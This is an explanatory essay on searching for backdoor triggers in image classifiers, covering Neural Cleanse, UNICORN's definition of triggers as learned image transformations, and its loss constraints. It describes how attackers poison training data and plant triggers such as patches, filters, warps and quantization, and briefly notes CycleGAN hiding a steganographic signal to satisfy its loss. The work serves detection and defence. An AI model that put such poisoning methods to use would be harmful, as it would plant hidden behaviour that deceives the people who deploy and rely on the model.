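# Searching for Backdoor Triggers as Learned Image Transformations

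## Backdoors in image classifiers and how defenders search for triggers

A backdoored image classifier is a neural network that labels ordinary pictures correctly but returns a label chosen by an attacker whenever a picture has been changed in a particular way. That change is the trigger, and the attacker's label is the target label. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify anyone who wears a certain sticker as the same person. A traffic-sign classifier might label any sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan.

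Trigger inversion tries to recover a working trigger from a trained model by optimization, without having seen the real one. Early methods looked for a small patch of pixels. Attackers have since built triggers that look nothing like a patch, using colour filters, geometric distortions and losses of numerical precision. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) proposed a single search method for all of these. It uses neural networks to learn a transformation of the image along with the trigger itself.

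Most such searches derive from a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are images altered so that an untampered model misclassifies them. They say an adversarial alteration works on one image and fails on others, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images, but only in a model that somebody has tampered with. In practice, some adversarial alterations also work on many images. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that a detector which finds a patch with a strong effect may have found either a trigger or an adversarial alteration. Their report closes a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, announced in 2019.

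### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) observed in *BadNets* that training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many users hand the job to a cloud service or adapt a network that someone else has trained. Whoever does the training can easily plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a target label and a trigger, stamps the trigger onto a random subset of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the network on the mixture.

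Backdoor attacks are measured by clean accuracy, the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target label. The attacker wants both to be high. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues followed the recipe on a classifier of 43 types of German traffic sign, using a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The backdoored model had an ASR of 97.40% and a clean accuracy of 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for an otherwise identical model trained on unpoisoned data. A buyer who tested the backdoored model only on clean images would therefore see a good classifier and no sign of the backdoor.

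Changing the labels can expose the attack, since a person who looks through the data may notice a stop sign marked as something else. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) distinguish such attacks from clean-label attacks, which alter the images but leave the labels correct. Someone other than the trainer can also poison the data. Large image collections often sit on many separate web domains, and Reese and colleagues recount a tactic from a 2023 security conference in which an attacker buys expired domains and serves altered images from addresses that developers still trust.

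A supplier can also tamper with a finished model. The Trojan Attack, an early example, does not require the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, then retrains the network on synthetic images. Other attackers edit the weights directly, and a few hide the backdoor in the architecture.

Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not turning up outside laboratories, and that scans of public model repositories with the programme's detectors have found no coordinated attack. However, these scans can find only the types of trigger that the detectors can recognise. Reese and colleagues expect attackers' incentives to grow, but for now almost all the evidence on detection comes from models that researchers backdoored themselves.

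### The kinds of trigger

Seven kinds of trigger matter for what follows.

- A patch is a small fixed block of colour, such as a 3 × 3 yellow square, that the attacker pastes at a fixed place.
- A blended overlay is a second picture, such as a cartoon cat, that the attacker mixes faintly into the whole image.
- A sinusoidal pattern (the attack's name is SIG) is a set of regular stripes whose brightness rises and falls like a sine wave.
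- A colour filter recolours the entire image, as the Instagram filters 1977, Kelvin and Moon do.
- A warp (WaNet) bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and pulled.
- Quantization (BppAttack) rounds the colours to fewer levels and scatters the rounding errors so that no visible bands appear.
- A sample-specific pattern (the input-aware attack, or IAD) is new for every image, and its designers meant it to fail on any other.

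Wang and colleagues test UNICORN on the first six. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the input-aware attack, among others, in *BAN*. The attack's designers ran a cross-trigger test to check whether the pattern for one image also worked on another. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, adds semantic triggers to the list. These are natural features, such as a pair of glasses, that an attacker can exploit without editing the picture.

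### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this setting has received a finished model and must decide whether to trust it. They can read every weight, so they can compute how any small change to the input would change the output. They also have a few correctly labelled clean images (ten per class in the standard UNICORN experiments), but no triggered ones. They do not know the training data, the trigger or the target label.

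Abad and colleagues describe access to clean images as a standard assumption, and count nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed as operating after training. Some defences assume more. In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give the defender images that already carry the attacker's triggers, which they concede is a near-oracle assumption. Such images let the defender compare the network's internal activity with and without the trigger, a comparison that otherwise requires finding the trigger first.

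Weight analysis skips the search for a trigger and instead looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It needs no images, so it is quick. But it usually requires a collection of clean and backdoored models to learn from, and it produces a suspicion score without recovering the trigger. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, though it requires much more computation.

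### Neural Cleanse, step by step

For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that, when applied in the same way to every picture, makes the model assign them all to that label. This change should normally be large, because it has to override what each picture shows. If the label is the target of a backdoor, however, the change need be no larger than the trigger, which already has this effect. A label is therefore suspect if it requires a much smaller change than other labels do.

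To turn this into something a computer can minimize, Wang and colleagues write the triggered image x′ as a blend of the clean image x and a pattern t:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt

The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern t holds a colour for each pixel. The original pixel is unchanged where m is 0, replaced by the pattern where m is 1, and blended where m is in between, so an m of 0.3 gives 70% original and 30% pattern. Earlier attackers used only zeros and ones. The search allows values in between because it uses gradient descent, which requires values it can adjust gradually.

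The search then picks one label, y, and looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ‖m‖₁

over the clean images. Here f is the model under inspection, whose weights stay fixed. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model confidently assigns the blended images to y. The second is the sum of all the mask's entries, which measures how much of the picture the trigger overwrites, and λ sets the price of each unit. Set the price too high and the mask shrinks until it no longer works; set it too low and the mask sprawls. The program therefore adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up at y.

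Since the defender does not know the target label, the search runs once for every label, and each run yields one mask. The defender must then decide whether the smallest mask is suspiciously small or just the smallest of a normal set. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) to decide. Suppose a ten-label model produces the following masks (the sizes are invented).

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
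|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 58 | 14 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 83 | 11 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 12 | 60 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 74 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 112 | 40 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 63 | 9 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 88 | 16 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 54 | 18 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 79 | 7 | 0.38 |

The median size is 72, halfway between 70 and 74. The third column gives each label's distance from the median, and the median of those ten distances is 12.5, which is the MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives 18.5. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 18.5. Labels 3 and 5 both exceed the threshold of 2, but only label 3 is suspect, because label 5's mask is unusually large, which does not indicate a backdoor. An ordinary standard deviation would have worked less well here, because the two extreme masks would have raised it to about 25 and lowered label 3's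 score to 2.3.

The test depends on most labels being uninfected, since otherwise the median could come from a backdoored label. It also produces false alarms when there are many labels, because a little over 2% of values on a normal curve fall more than two standard deviations below the middle. When Wang and colleagues scanned a backdoored face recognizer with 1,283 labels, they flagged the true target label and 23 uninfected ones, while chance alone would predict about 29. They consider such false alarms tolerable, arguing that the flagged labels really are easier to reach than the rest.

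A recovered trigger seldom matches the real one exactly. For the handwritten-digit model in the same experiments, the real square covered 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had size 12 and was in the same corner. For a model that carried the Trojan Attack, the real trigger had size 3,481, while the recovered one had size 311 and was in a different part of the image. These differences arise because the penalty removes every pixel the model can do without, and because the model never learned the trigger's exact shape.

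The method is also hard to optimize. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues attribute this to the product of m and t in the blend. Because each factor's best value depends on the other, the search tends to settle in poor solutions, with many mask entries that are tiny but not zero. In one of their tests, on 32 × 32 images and a normally trained model with no planted backdoor, the mask touched 725 of the 1,024 pixels. Small triggers can exist in normally trained models too. For example, if one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the glasses may come to act as a trigger for that person's name.

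### Why a pixel pattern is not enough

The blend formula imposes a deeper limit that better optimization would not remove. A blended overlay barely fits the formula. Chatterjee and colleagues use an overlay of 80% image and 20% noise, which means m is 0.2 everywhere. On a 32 × 32 image, that mask has a size of about 205, compared with 9 for a 3 × 3 patch, so the penalty on mask size steers the search away from it.

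A blend cannot reproduce filters or warps. Under the blend, a pixel's new value depends on its own old value and on the fixed numbers at that position, and it always moves part of the way towards t. A filter that deepens contrast makes dark pixels darker and light pixels lighter, and no single t can do both. The filter also acts on every pixel, and a mask strong enough to set all the colours would erase the picture underneath. With a warp, a pixel takes its new value from its neighbours. Two photographs might be equally bright at some position, while only the first has a dark area just to the left. A warp that shifts the content rightwards darkens that pixel in the first photograph and leaves it unchanged in the second, but a blend gives it the same new value in both. A search confined to blends can at best find some other pattern that happens to push the model towards the target label. Wang,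 Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, report that methods built on static patterns fail to detect models whose trigger is a change of image style.

### U-Net and SSIM

UNICORN applies the same blend to a learned representation of the image, then maps the result back to pixels. This requires a network that can turn one image into another and a way to check that the result still looks like the original.

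The network is a U-Net, a design that Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues introduced in 2015 for medical images. It shrinks an image in stages to gather information about large regions, then enlarges it in matching stages. Direct links carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage, so the output can keep sharp edges that the shrinking would otherwise have blurred.

The check is structural similarity, or SSIM, a score of how alike two images look, which equals 1 when they are identical. It slides a small window over both images, compares the average brightness, contrast and arrangement of light and dark at each position, and averages the results. A pixel-by-pixel difference can rate a slight overall brightening, which a viewer would hardly notice, as badly as scattered noise. SSIM gives the noisy image the lower score.

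## Writing every trigger as a transformation of the image

In UNICORN, Wang and colleagues define a trigger as a mask m and a pattern t that act on a converted version of the image. A function φ converts the image, and a second function, φ⁻¹, converts it back. The triggered image is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mt),

on the condition that φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x for every image x.

The formula first uses φ to rewrite the image as a list of numbers, which need not be pixel colours. It then blends fixed values into some of those numbers, partly or fully replacing them. Finally, φ⁻¹ turns the altered list back into an image. The condition ensures that an empty mask leaves the image unchanged, so any change comes from the blend.

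Turning down the bass on a recording changes almost every point of the sound wave, but it changes only the few numbers for the low notes when the recording is represented by its frequencies. Similarly, a trigger that alters every pixel differently in every image may be a small, fixed overwrite in some other representation.

If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to the pixel blend that *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun, 2023) describes as the well-established framework for trigger inversion. The definition therefore covers every trigger that Neural Cleanse could express, as well as others.

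### The four spaces

Wang and colleagues call each kind of representation an input space, and sort the eight attacks in their experiments into four of them.

| Space | Attacks | What the attacker alters | Settings in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Patch, blended overlay, sinusoidal pattern | Colours at given positions | A 3 × 3 yellow patch in the upper right corner; stripes of frequency 6 and magnitude 20 |
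| Signal | 1977, Kelvin and Moon filters | The whole image, through a signal-processing filter | The three Instagram filters |
| Feature | Warp (WaNet) | Abstract features, such as the way shapes bend | Warping strength 0.5, grid size 4 |
| Numerical | Quantization (BppAttack) | The precision of the numbers that store the image | A depth of 5 bits |

Wang and colleagues group attacks by example. They give no test for assigning a new attack to a space, and the feature and numerical spaces each contain only one attack. They write out φ only for the pixel space, where it leaves the image unchanged. The examples below give a φ for the other cases. In several of these examples, the boundary between the spaces is unclear.

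### Worked examples

The first example is the patch. Its mask is 1 at the nine positions in the corner and 0 elsewhere. Its pattern is yellow, which is (1, 1, 0) in red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. A blue pixel in the corner, (0.2, 0.3, 0.7), becomes (1, 1, 0), and pixels outside the corner keep their colours.

Some colour filters also fit the pixel formula. The CSS Working Group's *Filter Effects Module Level 1*, a standard for image effects on web pages, defines a contrast filter of strength a as ax + 0.5 − 0.5a. At a strength of 0.8 this gives 0.8x + 0.1, which turns a light pixel of 0.9 into 0.82 and a dark one of 0.1 into 0.18. This equals (1 − 0.2)x + 0.2 × 0.5, which blends the image with a mid-grey pattern using a mask of 0.2 everywhere. Neural Cleanse could represent this trigger exactly, but its penalty on mask size would steer the search away from it, as with a blended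 overlay.

A filter that raises the contrast at a strength of 1.2 computes 1.2x − 0.1. This would need a mask of −0.2, and masks cannot be negative. The filter can still be written with a valid mask if φ replaces each colour x by 1/(x − 0.5), the reciprocal of its difference from mid-grey. For example, a pixel of 0.7 is 0.2 above mid-grey, so φ gives 5. A mask of one sixth with a pattern of 0 reduces this to about 4.17. φ⁻¹ then takes the reciprocal, 0.24, and adds 0.5 to give 0.74, which matches the filter's output of 1.2 × 0.7 − 0.1. The reciprocal is undefined at 0.5, but no pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image has that value, since it would be 127.5 on the scale of 0 to 255.

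A gamma curve, such as x^0.8, brightens the middle tones and leaves black and white unchanged. No pixel blend can do this. With any mask above 0, a blend leaves only one colour unchanged, the colour of the pattern, whereas the gamma curve keeps both 0 and 1 in place. The logarithm solves the problem, because the logarithm of x^0.8 is 0.8 times the logarithm of x. In that representation the trigger is a mask of 0.2 with a pattern of 0. A pixel of 0.25 has a natural logarithm of −1.386, the blend shrinks it to −1.109, and φ⁻¹ turns that into about 0.33. (Black needs a small offset, since zero has no logarithm.)

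Greyscale conversion mixes the colour channels. According to the CSS standard, each channel of the result is 0.2126 of the old red plus 0.7152 of the old green plus 0.0722 of the old blue. A pixel blend cannot reproduce this, because it computes the new red from the old red alone. If φ describes each pixel by its brightness and by how far its red and blue differ from that brightness, the trigger overwrites the two differences with 0. For example, a pixel of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a brightness of about 0.47 and differences of 0.33 and −0.27. Setting both differences to 0 makes all three channels about 0.47, which is grey.

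Real photo filters combine such steps. *CSSgram*, a library on GitHub that imitates Instagram filters, including 1977, Kelvin and Moon, builds them from filter functions and colour overlays. Two pixel blends in a row make another pixel blend. For example, two masks of 0.2 act like a single mask of 0.36. A filter that only reduces contrast and adds plain blended overlays would therefore still fit the old formula. A filter that also increases contrast or mixes channels needs a φ that handles all the steps at once.

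Wang and colleagues place the sinusoidal attack in the pixel space, but only one version of it fits there. In that version, Chatterjee and colleagues blend fixed stripes into the image at 20% strength, which is an ordinary overlay. If an attacker instead adds the stripes to the image, every pixel under a bright stripe rises by the same amount, say 0.08. A blend can only approximate this, because it moves a pixel further the more that pixel differs from the pattern. If φ turns x into e^(−x), the match is exact under the bright stripes, because adding 0.08 to x multiplies e^(−x) by about 0.923, which is the same as blending with a mask of 0.077 and a pattern of 0. The dark stripes need e^x instead.

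For a warp, the converted image must include a displacement map, which the original does not contain. The CSS standard includes an effect that bends a picture according to such a map. For each position in the output, the computer reads a distance from the map, moves by that distance, and copies the colour from the new position. With the scale set to 8, a map value of 0.75 means copying the colour from two pixels to the right, and the neutral value of 0.5 means not moving. φ can therefore turn an image into a pair, the image and a neutral map. The trigger overwrites the map and leaves the image numbers unchanged, and φ⁻¹ redraws the image according to the map. If the pair is untouched, φ⁻¹ returns the original image, as the condition requires.

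Quantization also splits the image into two parts. At 5 bits, the 256 possible values of a colour are reduced to 32 levels, spaced 8 apart. In the simplest version, φ splits each value into the level at or below it and the remainder, so 173 becomes 168 and 5. The trigger overwrites the remainder with 0, and φ⁻¹ adds the two parts, giving 168. Because BppAttack scatters its rounding errors, a single fixed remainder describes it only roughly. The split also changes abruptly at each level, since 167 becomes 160 and 7 but 168 becomes 168 and 0. The networks in UNICORN change their output gradually as the input changes, so they can approximate these jumps only with very steep slopes.

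### How many triggers fit the definition

Wang and colleagues describe their definition as more general than earlier ones, but do not examine whether it excludes any triggers. The reasoning that follows is not theirs, and it depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that φ be invertible.

Read literally, the definition requires only φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x, and allows φ to map images into a larger space, as it did for the warp. Every conceivable trigger then fits. Let F be any function at all that turns one image into another, and let φ attach one extra number, a flag, to each image:

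φ(x) = (x, 0).

Let φ⁻¹ return the image x unchanged if the flag is 0, and F(x) if the flag is 1. The condition holds because φ always sets the flag to 0. The mask is 0 on every pixel and 1 on the flag, and the pattern sets the flag to 1. The triggered image is then φ⁻¹(x, 1), which is F(x).

Here F could paste a patch, compute a new pattern for every image, or replace every image with the same photograph of a frog. It could also be an adversarial alteration in a model that nobody has tampered with. The construction works because the condition constrains φ⁻¹ only on representations that φ produces from real images. The overwrite sets the flag to 1, which φ never does, so φ⁻¹ can map the resulting representation to any image.

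Even if extra coordinates are forbidden, φ can still free a coordinate for the flag by storing two colour values in a single coordinate. This is possible because digital images use only 256 values per colour, while a coordinate of the representation can be any number. For example, φ can store the values 173 and 42 as 173 × 256 + 42 = 44,330, from which φ⁻¹ can recover both. A neural network would struggle to learn this particular code, but the definition allows it.

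The size of the mask also no longer measures how much of the picture the trigger overwrites. In the flag construction, the mask covers a single number whether F changes one pixel or all of them. A small mask in a freely chosen representation is therefore weak evidence that a viewer would notice little change. UNICORN measures that separately by computing an SSIM score on the finished picture.

A stricter reading makes φ a bijection, a perfect two-way match in which every image has one representation and every representation belongs to one image. This leaves no spare representations in which φ⁻¹ could do as it liked, and the definition now excludes some triggers. A left-right flip is an example. Flipping a picture twice restores it, so overwriting its representation twice would have to restore the representation. Take any one number u in the representation. The first overwrite turns it into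 (1 − m)u + mt, and the second gives

(1 − m)²u + (1 − (1 − m)²)t.

This equals u for every u only if (1 − m)² = 1, so m must be 0 or 2. Masks lie between 0 and 1, so m must be 0, which leaves the image unchanged. For example, with a mask of 0.2 and a pattern of 0, a value of 1 becomes 0.8 and then 0.64 instead of returning to 1.

The same argument excludes inverting the colours, swapping red with blue, and any other change that restores the original image after a fixed number of repetitions. A square image is restored after four quarter turns, and a 32-pixel-wide image after 32 sideways shifts of one pixel, if the column that leaves one side returns on the other. Repeatedly pasting a patch or applying the gamma curve does not restore the original. A second paste changes nothing further, and the gamma curve takes a pixel from 0.25 to 0.33, then to 0.41, and on towards white.

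*Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for neural ODEs, a type of invertible network. A neural ODE moves each input along a continuous path, and a network sets the direction and speed at every point. Two paths can never meet, since they would have to continue together from the meeting point. A neural ODE therefore cannot turn every number x into −x, because the path from 1 starts above the path from 0 and would have to cross it to end below. The paper shows that appending p zeros to an input of p numbers gives the paths enough room to go around each other. A neural ODE can then represent any continuous mapping of the original space onto itself that has a continuous inverse.

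Their obstacle is that the paths are continuous, while the obstacle for the flip is that overwriting pulls values towards the pattern. The two obstacles overlap for a two-pixel image, where a flip swaps the values. Images with two equal pixels stay fixed and form a line that divides the other images into two halves. A path from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) would have to cross that line, which the theorem rules out. In larger images, the symmetric images are too few to form such a barrier, so the theorem does not cover flips in general. Spare coordinates remove both obstacles, however.

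Definition 1 therefore does little to narrow the search by itself. Under the literal reading, it admits every function from images to images, including many that have nothing to do with a backdoor. Sun wants a recovered trigger to be successful, meaning that it still has a high attack success rate, and faithful, meaning that it is close to the true trigger. A search over all functions could easily find a trigger that is successful but not faithful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that direct inversion yields "general transformations which are not specific to the injected backdoor". Any selectivity UNICORN has must come from the networks that represent φ and φ⁻¹, and from the penalties on them.

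### Two U-Nets joined by a penalty

UNICORN uses two identical U-Nets, P in place of φ and Q in place of φ⁻¹. Wang and colleagues chose neural networks because they can approximate almost any function. This helps the search find unfamiliar triggers, but it also makes the search almost permissive enough to fit anything.

The design of the two networks does not guarantee that they are inverses, so Q(P(x)) can be quite different from x at the start of a search. The search adds a penalty on the cycle error, ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖, to push the networks towards undoing each other on the clean images. The standard setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, uses 100 clean images. The definition requires an exact match on every image.

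The penalty also works in only one direction, comparing x with Q(P(x)) but never a representation z with P(Q(z)). Without that second comparison, the two networks approximate the literal reading of the definition and not the bijection. When the search applies the trigger, Q receives a representation that the mask has overwritten, which P may never produce from a clean image. The cycle error does not measure Q's output for such a representation. Only the other parts of the search objective do, and they depend on which label the model gives the output and how much it resembles the original image.

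CycleGAN, a well-known method for translating one type of image into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, trains one network for each direction and penalizes reconstruction errors in both. As *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) explains, this two-way penalty is meant to make the mapping a bijection, but the networks satisfied it in an unintended way. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) showed experimentally that the translated image looked realistic but contained a nearly invisible, high-frequency signal that encoded the original. The second network used this signal to reconstruct the original.

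A low cycle error thus shows that enough information about the image survives the conversion, but not how the network has stored it. Wang and colleagues report that the cycle error fell smoothly during a search for the 1977 filter. This is evidence that the optimization works, but it doesn't show whether the filter is a simple, natural overwrite in the learned representation or the network stores the image in a hidden code. The steganography experiments also matter for trigger inversion because they connect the hidden signal to adversarial examples. One trained network makes small changes to an image that control the output of another. A trigger search should avoid producing adversarial changes that fool the model under inspection, but two networks trained together are flexible enough to produce them.

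*Focus on Content not Noise* removes hidden signals from CycleGAN's generated images by adding a filter that strips out their highest frequencies. CycleGAN was used to make artificial microscope pictures of cell nuclei for training other software, and that software found nuclei better when the filter was in place. A trigger search could not simply copy this step, because the scattered rounding errors of BppAttack are also fine, high-frequency detail. A filter strong enough to remove a hidden code might remove the trigger too.

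P, Q, m and t together form one function from images to images, and splitting it into these parts is a choice. Wang and colleagues had already searched for such a function directly with a single U-Net in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. The split adds a mask whose size the search can limit, and a requirement that the conversion preserve the image when the mask is empty.

### Networks that are invertible by construction

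Some neural networks have exact inverses, so they would need no penalty on cycle error. The best known are normalizing flows, which researchers use mainly to model probability distributions. According to *Flowification* (Máté, Golling and colleagues, 2022), a flow is invertible, so its output has as many numbers as its input, and it tracks how each step changes the likelihood of the data. A trigger search would need only the invertibility.

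Many flows achieve it with a coupling layer. The layer splits its input into two parts, u₁ and u₂, and computes

v₁ = u₁ and v₂ = a(u₁)u₂ + b(u₁),

where a and b are neural networks and a never outputs zero. To reverse the step, the computer reads u₁ directly from v₁, calculates a and b again, and solves for u₂. Suppose u₁ is 3 and u₂ is 5, and the networks return a = 2 and b = 1 for an input of 3. Then v₂ is 11, and the reverse step gives (11 − 1)/2 = 5. Because the computer only ever runs a and b forwards, they can be as complicated as the designer likes, as *Conditional Recurrent Flow* (2018) points out. Later layers change the part that this one left alone.

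RealNVP, an early flow of this type, rearranges the channels between layers in a fixed way. Glow, a later one, learns how to mix them. According to *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a paper on particle detectors, this lets the model capture more flexible dependencies between channels.

*Analyzing Inverse Problems with Invertible Neural Networks* (2018) argues that training for cycle consistency forces models to become invertible anyway, so fully invertible networks are a natural choice. This supports using them wherever a method relies on cycle error. The argument is weaker for UNICORN because its penalty covers only one direction, and a pair of networks can satisfy it while being far from a bijection.

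Results from a different problem suggest that learning an inverse separately can be hard. *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) trains a flow that turns images into random noise, freezes it, and then trains a second, unrestricted network to turn the noise back into images. According to the paper, a single reconstruction loss constrains this direct mapping too little for the second network to learn a reliable inverse. UNICORN also relies on one reconstruction loss, but its task is easier because it trains both networks together, so P can learn a representation that is easy for Q to reverse, and because that representation does not have to look like noise.

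If φ were exactly invertible, it would determine φ⁻¹ completely. The trigger search could no longer choose how φ⁻¹ acts on overwritten representations, and the flag construction would fail because there would be no spare coordinate. The definition would therefore restrict which triggers the search can return.

*How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) notes that the special structure of invertible networks may limit what they can express. A more specific problem for trigger inversion follows from the argument about flips. A geometric trigger that only rearranges pixels always restores the image after enough repetitions, so no bijection can turn it into an overwrite. This argument does not apply to WaNet's warps, which move pixels by fractions of a position and average neighbouring colours, losing some detail each time. It remains unclear whether an exactly invertible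 network could represent those warps well. A designer could follow Zhang and colleagues and append zeros to the image before it enters the network, but with enough zeros the spare coordinates can again act as a flag, and every trigger fits.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trigger search built on exactly invertible networks. The nearest work uses related tools. *TrojFlow* (Qi and Xu, 2024) studies how an attacker can plant a backdoor in generative models that learn a flow from noise to data. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) reports that a backdoored model responds to many variations of the trigger it learned, so its defence trains generative networks to produce the whole range of working triggers instead of a single one. The paper does not present those networks as invertible, and they generate trigger patterns without converting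 the image into another representation.

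## The loss function and its constraints

The two U-Nets in UNICORN can learn almost any change to an image, so the loss function has to steer them towards the backdoor. For each label y that might be the target, gradient descent adjusts P, Q, m and t to minimize

ℓ(f(x′), y) + w₁‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂‖m‖ − w₃SSIM(x′, x) + w₄L_dis

over the clean images. Here x′ = Q((1 − m)P(x) + mt) is the triggered image and L_dis is the disentanglement loss. Wang and colleagues set a threshold for every term except the first.

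| Term | Default threshold | What it is meant to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Target-label loss | None | Changes that do not affect the model's answer |
| Cycle error | Below 0.01 | Networks that alter the image even when the mask is empty |
| Mask size | Below 10% of the representation | Triggers that overwrite most of the image's content |
| SSIM | Above 0.85 | Results that no longer look like the original |
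| Disentanglement loss | Below 0.5 | Changes that work only alongside particular image content |

### The target label and the limits on the image

The target-label loss is the cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Only this term and the disentanglement loss push the search toward the target label. Without them, an empty mask and a pair of networks that undo each other would be a perfect solution.

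The cycle error keeps the trigger inside the mask. Without it, P and Q could together alter every image so that the model misclassifies it, while m stayed at zero and the limit on mask size had no effect.

The formula does not specify the measure of distance, which determines how strict the threshold of 0.01 is. If the measure is the average difference per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold allows an average error of about 2.5 steps out of 255. Wang and colleagues used the mean squared difference for a similar limit in FeatureRE, their earlier search with a single U-Net. On that measure, 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 25 steps. Even the stricter measure allows a very faint trigger, such as rounding colours to the nearest of 32 levels. This moves each value by only about 2 steps on average, so P and Q could round every image with an empty mask and still meet the constraint.

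The limit on mask size carries over from Neural Cleanse. Without it, the mask could equal 1 everywhere, and the triggered image would be Q(t), the same picture for every input. That picture could be an airplane. The cycle error would not prevent this, because it compares images only when no trigger is present.

SSIM also excludes the airplane, since an airplane doesn't look like a photograph of a dog. When Wang and colleagues removed the SSIM term, the main contents of the pictures became hard to make out. They show this with example images but give no success rates for that version.

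SSIM is an imperfect guide for a search, however. As *Understanding SSIM* sets out, the sliding window covers 11 × 11 pixels and gives most weight to its centre, and the score at each position is the product of its brightness, contrast and structure parts. If the average brightness in the window is a in one image and b in the other, the brightness part is

(2ab + C)/(a² + b² + C),

where C is a small constant. Ignoring C, raising the brightness from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.98, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 gives 0.60. The same increase therefore costs far more in a shadow than in a mid-grey area, which could push the search away from a filter that lightens shadows. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) warn in *Understanding SSIM* that a network trained with SSIM as its loss function can be guided in the wrong direction.

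### How the disentanglement constraint works

A change can meet all these limits and still be an ordinary adversarial alteration. The disentanglement constraint is meant to select changes that affect the model the way a backdoor does. It applies to the model's features, the numbers the network computes partway through. If a trigger works on every picture, the features that respond to it should produce the target label regardless of the other features.

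Wang and colleagues turn this into a test that the search repeats at each step.

1. Split the model at its last convolutional layer. The first part, h, turns an image into features, and the second part, g, turns features into a label.
2. Create a feature mask m′ with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. By default it may cover about 10% of them.
3. Apply the current trigger to a clean image x, compute the features h(x′), and keep the part that m′ selects.
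4. Compute the features of a different clean image, and keep the part that m′ leaves out.
5. Add the two parts, run g on the result, and calculate the cross-entropy for the target label.
6. Use the gradient to adjust the feature mask and the trigger together.

The disentanglement loss L_dis is the cross-entropy from step 5 plus the size of m′. The threshold of 0.5 applies to the cross-entropy alone, so for a single image, the model must give the target label a probability of at least 61%.

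Suppose a network has four features and two labels, airplane and ship (the numbers are invented). The airplane score is 1.2 times the second feature, and the ship score is the first feature plus the fourth. A triggered picture of a dog has the features (0.2, 5.0, 0.9, 0.1), and a clean picture of a ship has (1.4, 0.3, 0.2, 2.0). If m′ selects only the second feature from the triggered picture, the combination is (1.4, 5.0, 0.2, 2.0). Airplane scores 6.0 and ship scores 3.4. The cross-entropy for airplane is 0.07, so the constraint holds. If the trigger had raised the second feature only to 2.5, airplane would score 3.0, which is below ship's 3.4. The cross-entropy would be 0.91, and the gradient step would change the trigger to raise that feature further.

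Wang and colleagues write the constraint as A_c ⊥ A_b, meaning that the trigger's features are perpendicular to the rest. But if every value in m′ is 0 or 1, the two parts never share a feature, so they are perpendicular for any pair of images and any model. The requirement that the combination produce the target label constrains the search instead. The paper also has a small inconsistency, since the formal problem statement takes the remaining features from the clean version of the same image, while the loss takes them from a different image. Using a different image is the harder test, because the trigger must then work alongside content it was not applied to.

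The constraint does not fully distinguish triggers from the ordinary features of a class. In the example, a clean photograph of an airplane would also raise the second feature and might pass the same test. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that classes with strong or unusual features can produce false alarms in models with no backdoor. Its method steers the search away from the features that normally identify the suspected class. UNICORN's loss has no term for this. It relies on SSIM to stop the search from drawing an airplane, but SSIM may not stop a faint alteration that activates the same features.

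### Evidence that backdoors behave this way

Wang and colleagues base their argument for the constraint on what a successful attack must achieve. High clean accuracy requires features that vary with the picture's content, and a high ASR requires the model's output not to depend on that content when the trigger is present. This makes the constraint plausible but does not prove it, because a trigger could work by suppressing the features of the true class. Swapping in features from another clean image would then restore the evidence for that other image's label.

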